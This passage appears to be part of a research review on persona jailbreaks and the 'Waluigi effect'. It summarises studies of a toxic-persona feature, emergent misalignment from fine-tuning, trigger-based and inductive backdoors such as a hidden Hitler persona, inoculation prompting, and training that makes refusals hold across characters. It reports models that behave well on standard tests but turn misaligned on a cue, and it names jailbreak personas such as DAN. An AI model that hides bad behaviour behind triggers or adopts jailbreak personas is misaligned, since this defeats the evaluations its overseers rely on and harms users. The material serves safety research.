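Persona jailbreaks activate this feature. It was more active on a persona jailbreak than on a harmless instruction in 96% of random pairs, and more active on a persona jailbreak than on another kind of jailbreak in 93%. The second figure may mean less than it seems to, because many of the "other jailbreaks" may have been ordinary prompts. The researchers say they took 15,000 jailbreak prompts from the collection by Shen and colleagues, but users had identified fewer than a tenth of the prompts in that collection as jailbreaks. The researchers also defined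 a persona jailbreak as one with a "transgressive" character, so the test does not show how the feature responds to a gentle character who gets past a refusal.

Because the autoencoder learned its features from the base model, the toxic persona must have existed before OpenAI trained the Assistant. Fine-tuning seems to activate this persona because the persona makes the bad examples easier to predict. When the researchers increased the feature in the original chatbot without fine-tuning it, the model became better at predicting every set of wrong advice and worse at predicting almost every set of correct advice.

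The researchers also conclude that general misalignment is "easy to specify", since a simple reward for wrong answers was enough to produce it. This resembles Cleo Nardo's description-length argument, except that the short description here is of a kind of speaker found in ordinary text and does not depend on a reference to the Assistant. They did not test whether training the Assistant had made the feature easier to activate.

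Most of the other nine features concern sarcasm, satire or fiction. The closest to a literal inversion is a feature for sarcastic advice on what not to do, which describes the opposite of common sense. Increasing the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while increasing a satire feature did produce factual errors. A single character with all the Assistant's traits reversed should have been both harmful and dishonest.

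After training that rewarded wrong answers, versions of o3-mini sometimes mentioned the character they were playing in their reasoning, such as a "bad boy" persona, DAN or "AntiGPT". The last two names probably come from the many web pages about jailbreaks. If so, a model could have learned an opposite of ChatGPT from what people have written about one, even if training the Assistant does nothing to create it.

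The bad character was also easy to remove, at least from the model's outward behavior. Fewer than 150 examples of secure code brought misalignment in one fine-tuned GPT-4o down to 0.1%, and a similar number of correct health answers brought it down to 0.5%.

### Characters that return on cue

Standard tests can miss bad behaviour that appears only in certain contexts. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversation. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the usual test questions, but to 25% when the prompt asked for a code-like format. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were recipes for poisonous fish dishes and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model then gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of requests from a user bored on a fishing trip, and to none from a user bored on a road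 trip.

This resembles Nardo's disguised waluigi, which behaves well until the right moment, but the cues came from the bad examples, not from anything the models had learned about being good. Further training also greatly weakened the effect. After training on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to only 0.41% of questions with the coding cue, still about ten times the rate without it.

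In early 2026, Su, Zhou and colleagues, in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned two open chatbots to answer everyday questions in the voice of an evil, sycophantic or hallucinating assistant. They then tried to bring out each character by making harmful requests in prompts that suited it, and counted a success only if the reply gave usable harmful content. The table shows the success rates before and after fine-tuning.

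| Character | Llama 3.1 8B, before | Llama 3.1 8B, after | Qwen 2.5 14B, before | Qwen 2.5 14B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 1% | 76% | 0% | 81% |
| Sycophantic | 0% | 56% | 0% | 45% |
| Hallucinating | 0% | 72% | 0% | 81% |

The design is close to a test of the facilitation claim, except that Su and colleagues trained the villain and not its opposite. The low rates before fine-tuning suggest that the earlier safety training had not created a villain that a matching prompt could bring out. But the models did not have to learn villainy from nothing. Moskvoretskii and colleagues had found a usable "evil" direction very early in another base model's training. The fine-tuning probably made the models much more likely to produce a character they could already write.

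A character's morals may matter less here than they seem to. The hallucinating character confidently invents facts but has no wish to hurt anyone, yet it did as well as the evil one on Qwen and nearly as well on Llama. This may be because fine-tuning weakens refusals whatever the character. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) suggests that this happened in its own experiments. Su and colleagues could have tested this explanation by fine-tuning a model on a harmless character, such as a pirate, and making the same harmful requests.

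Su and colleagues found more activity along an "evil" direction when persona prompts succeeded than when direct requests failed. But the two cases differ in both the type of prompt and whether it succeeded, so either could explain the difference. They acknowledge that this part of their evidence is correlational.

They also trained versions in which the character appeared only after a trigger, such as a rare word. Without the trigger, these models refused 92% to 97% of harmful requests. With the trigger and a matching prompt, 44% to 95% of the requests succeeded. The trigger can be arbitrary. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes models that gave risky financial advice in response to a random code, a date, a string of digits or a rare persona (a homunculus made by alchemy). In all four cases, extra training to preserve the default persona kept the bad advice largely confined to the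 trigger. So a cue that brings out a bad character may have had no natural connection to it before training.

### A villain inferred from harmless facts

In late 2025, Betley, Cocola and colleagues published work on inductive backdoors. A backdoor is behaviour that a model shows only in response to a particular cue. In an inductive backdoor, the model has to infer much of that behaviour from training examples that never show it. According to Dubiński and colleagues, one data set contained about 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers, written in a distinctive format, that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner as a favourite composer. After training on it, GPT-4.1 normally behaved as ChatGPT, but in that format it took on Hitler's identity and became broadly misaligned.

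The innocent facts in the training pointed to Hitler, and the model could fill in the rest from what it had read about him. Its move from those facts to a villain does not appear to be an inversion, because the training did not describe a good person whose traits the model could reverse.

Dubiński and colleagues used this data set to study inoculation prompting, in which researchers explicitly instruct the model to produce the unwanted behaviour during training. The instruction then accounts for the behaviour, so the model is less likely to adopt it as part of its default character. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a model trained on Spanish replies in capital letters could end up writing Spanish in normal letters or English in capitals, depending on which trait it had been told to produce during training.

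For the Hitler data, the added instruction told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. The researchers trained ten models and excluded one in which the method had failed. When prompted without the instruction, most of the remaining models called themselves Hitler in at most 1% of replies to prompts in the special format. The rate was 31% for models trained without inoculation. When the instruction was included, the inoculated models' rate was close to 100%.

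Telling the models never to adopt an unexpected character also made them answer as Hitler again in a substantial share of replies. This is the study's most Waluigi-like result, since Nardo argued that a rule can prompt its own violation. However, unrelated prompts that shared only a few words with the training instruction had a similar effect, so the models may have been responding to the wording rather than the prohibition. With a different training instruction, only prompts very close to it made the models answer as Hitler again. In another test, GPT-4.1 learned to give wrong answers to trivia questions from replies it had written itself. Instructing it to give right answers then produced no misalignment.

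The models also took on Hitler's name far more often than his values. With the original training instruction, they nearly always answered "Hitler" when asked their name, but only 13% of their answers to the general test questions were misaligned. A jailbreak that gets a model to call itself by a villain's name is therefore weak evidence that the model is following the villain's values.

### What a warning teaches

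If Nardo is right that rules appear near violations, warnings in training text can teach a model to do what they forbid. Enkhbayar (2025) tested a similar idea in *Learning from Negative Examples* by fine-tuning a small Llama model on insecure code. One version was trained on the code presented as correct, and another on the code with explicit warnings not to use it. Other versions were given only written descriptions of the security flaws, passing references to them, or extra examples of secure code.

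| Training material | Replies with insecure code |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 16.7% |
| Insecure code presented as correct | 83.3% |
| Insecure code with warnings | 76.7% |
| Descriptions of the flaws, without code | 33.3% |
| Passing references | 23.3% |
| Extra secure code | 10.0% |

The warnings made little or no difference, but the test was so small that it could easily have missed a modest benefit. Every percentage is a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests only about 30 replies per version, so the gap between 83.3% and 76.7% would be two replies.

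Every reply from the version trained with warnings also included the warning format. The model had learned that a warning comes before insecure code, and it reproduced both rather than rebelling against the warning. The experiment did not test for hostility, and it covered one model with 3 billion parameters and one kind of content.

Safety training mostly avoids this problem because its examples show the assistant refusing, rather than giving a warning followed by the forbidden answer. The secure-code version is the nearest equivalent here, and it produced insecure code least often. If showing a model good behaviour made the opposite more likely, this version should have produced insecure code more often than the original model. But the experiment suggests that training on pages of jailbroken replies can teach a model to write more such replies, even when the pages condemn them.

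### Whether a trained character can be displaced

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, trained three small open chatbots to have new default characters. They used 11 characters, including a loving, a sarcastic and a malicious one. For each, they wrote about ten first-person statements of its traits. They trained the chatbot to prefer replies written in that character over its own usual replies, then trained it on 12,000 texts in which it described itself or talked with a copy of itself.

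To measure the change, the researchers let each chatbot choose between two traits, such as pedantic and supportive, and act on its choice without naming it. A judge model guessed the choice from the reply. From 25,000 replies, the researchers calculated a preference score for each of about 150 traits. Training on the loving character reduced the preference for traits such as arrogance, and training on the malicious one made the chatbots more argumentative and less remorseful. The preference for opposing traits fell in every case, even though the written statements described only the desired character.

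The models seem to link a trait with its opposite, as Nardo assumed, but training them on the trait made them less inclined to show the opposite. This is evidence against a simple Waluigi effect, though not a full test, because the models chose freely and were not prompted to play the opposite character. Researchers could test this by asking both the loving chatbot and the original to play someone cruel and, as a control, a pirate. Maiya and colleagues have published the loving models, so the test would need no new training.

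The researchers tested whether a user could make the chatbots drop their characters. They added instructions to stop role-playing and speak naturally, then used a classifier to check which character was still recognisable. Chatbots that had their character only from a system prompt often dropped it, and then usually sounded like a generic helpful assistant rather than the opposite of the role. Trained characters held up better on average than those produced by prompts or steering.

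In another test, the original chatbot wrote the first reply and the trained one had to continue. The classifier's score for recognising the trained character, where 1 is perfect, was 0.95 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen and 0.95 for Gemma. Without the training on self-descriptions and conversations, the scores were 0.79, 0.66 and 0.84. A character that training has made the default can therefore return after text in another voice, but this gives no reason to expect the same of an opposite character that training has discouraged. The scores are averages over all 11 characters, so they do not show whether the malicious one persisted as strongly as the others.

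*Story Imprinting* also found that models take up traits by resemblance. In a repeat of the experiment on GPT-4.1 with dismissive, sarcastic and saboteur characters, the Assistant picked up habits less often overall, but there was still a clear difference between the helpful characters and the others.

### Making refusals independent of the character

If role-play jailbreaks work because safety training does not reach unfamiliar characters, training that covers many characters should stop them. Li and colleagues tried this with the hostile characters from their automated search. Their aim was that a character p should not affect the chance of a safe reply to a harmful request q:

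π(safe reply | p, q) ≈ π(safe reply | q)

They built training examples from 100 characters found by the search, each with a safe reply to prefer and a harmful one to avoid. They also added a penalty for letting the character change the model's response to a harmful request:

penalty = D(π(· | q) ‖ π(· | p, q))

D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The penalty is large when a reply that is likely without the character, usually a refusal, is unlikely with it. The model's behaviour without a character is the fixed standard, so training can reduce the penalty only by changing how the model behaves in character.

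The researchers tested the result on characters they had developed against a different model and kept out of training. The table shows the average success rate across seven sets of harmful requests.

| Training | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 60.1% | 30.2% |
| Preference training alone | 44.7% | 15.2% |
| Training on example replies alone | 12.2% | 7.5% |
| Full method without the penalty | 9.9% | 7.2% |
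| Full method | 5.4% | 5.2% |

Every kind of extra training lowered the success rate, but if the facilitation claim were right, more safety training should have made hostile characters easier to use. Most of the improvement came without the penalty, so showing the model safe replies, including some in character, probably helped most. The theory of mismatched generalization predicts this result. A modest drawback of the training was that refusals of harmless requests rose from 5.4% to 9.1% for Qwen and from 12.8% to 17.9% for Llama.

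The models could still role-play. Their scores for staying in character fell only slightly, from 2.83 to 2.82 for Qwen and from 2.69 to 2.63 for Llama. A model can apparently keep a character's voice while making the Assistant's decisions about harmful requests. This separation should have been much harder if playing a character always meant adopting all of its values.

The reported tests do not include a new search for characters that jailbreak the retrained models, and such a search might find some. Success rates measure harmful content rather than hostility, so a retrained model might still play a convincing villain who insults the user and refuses to help.
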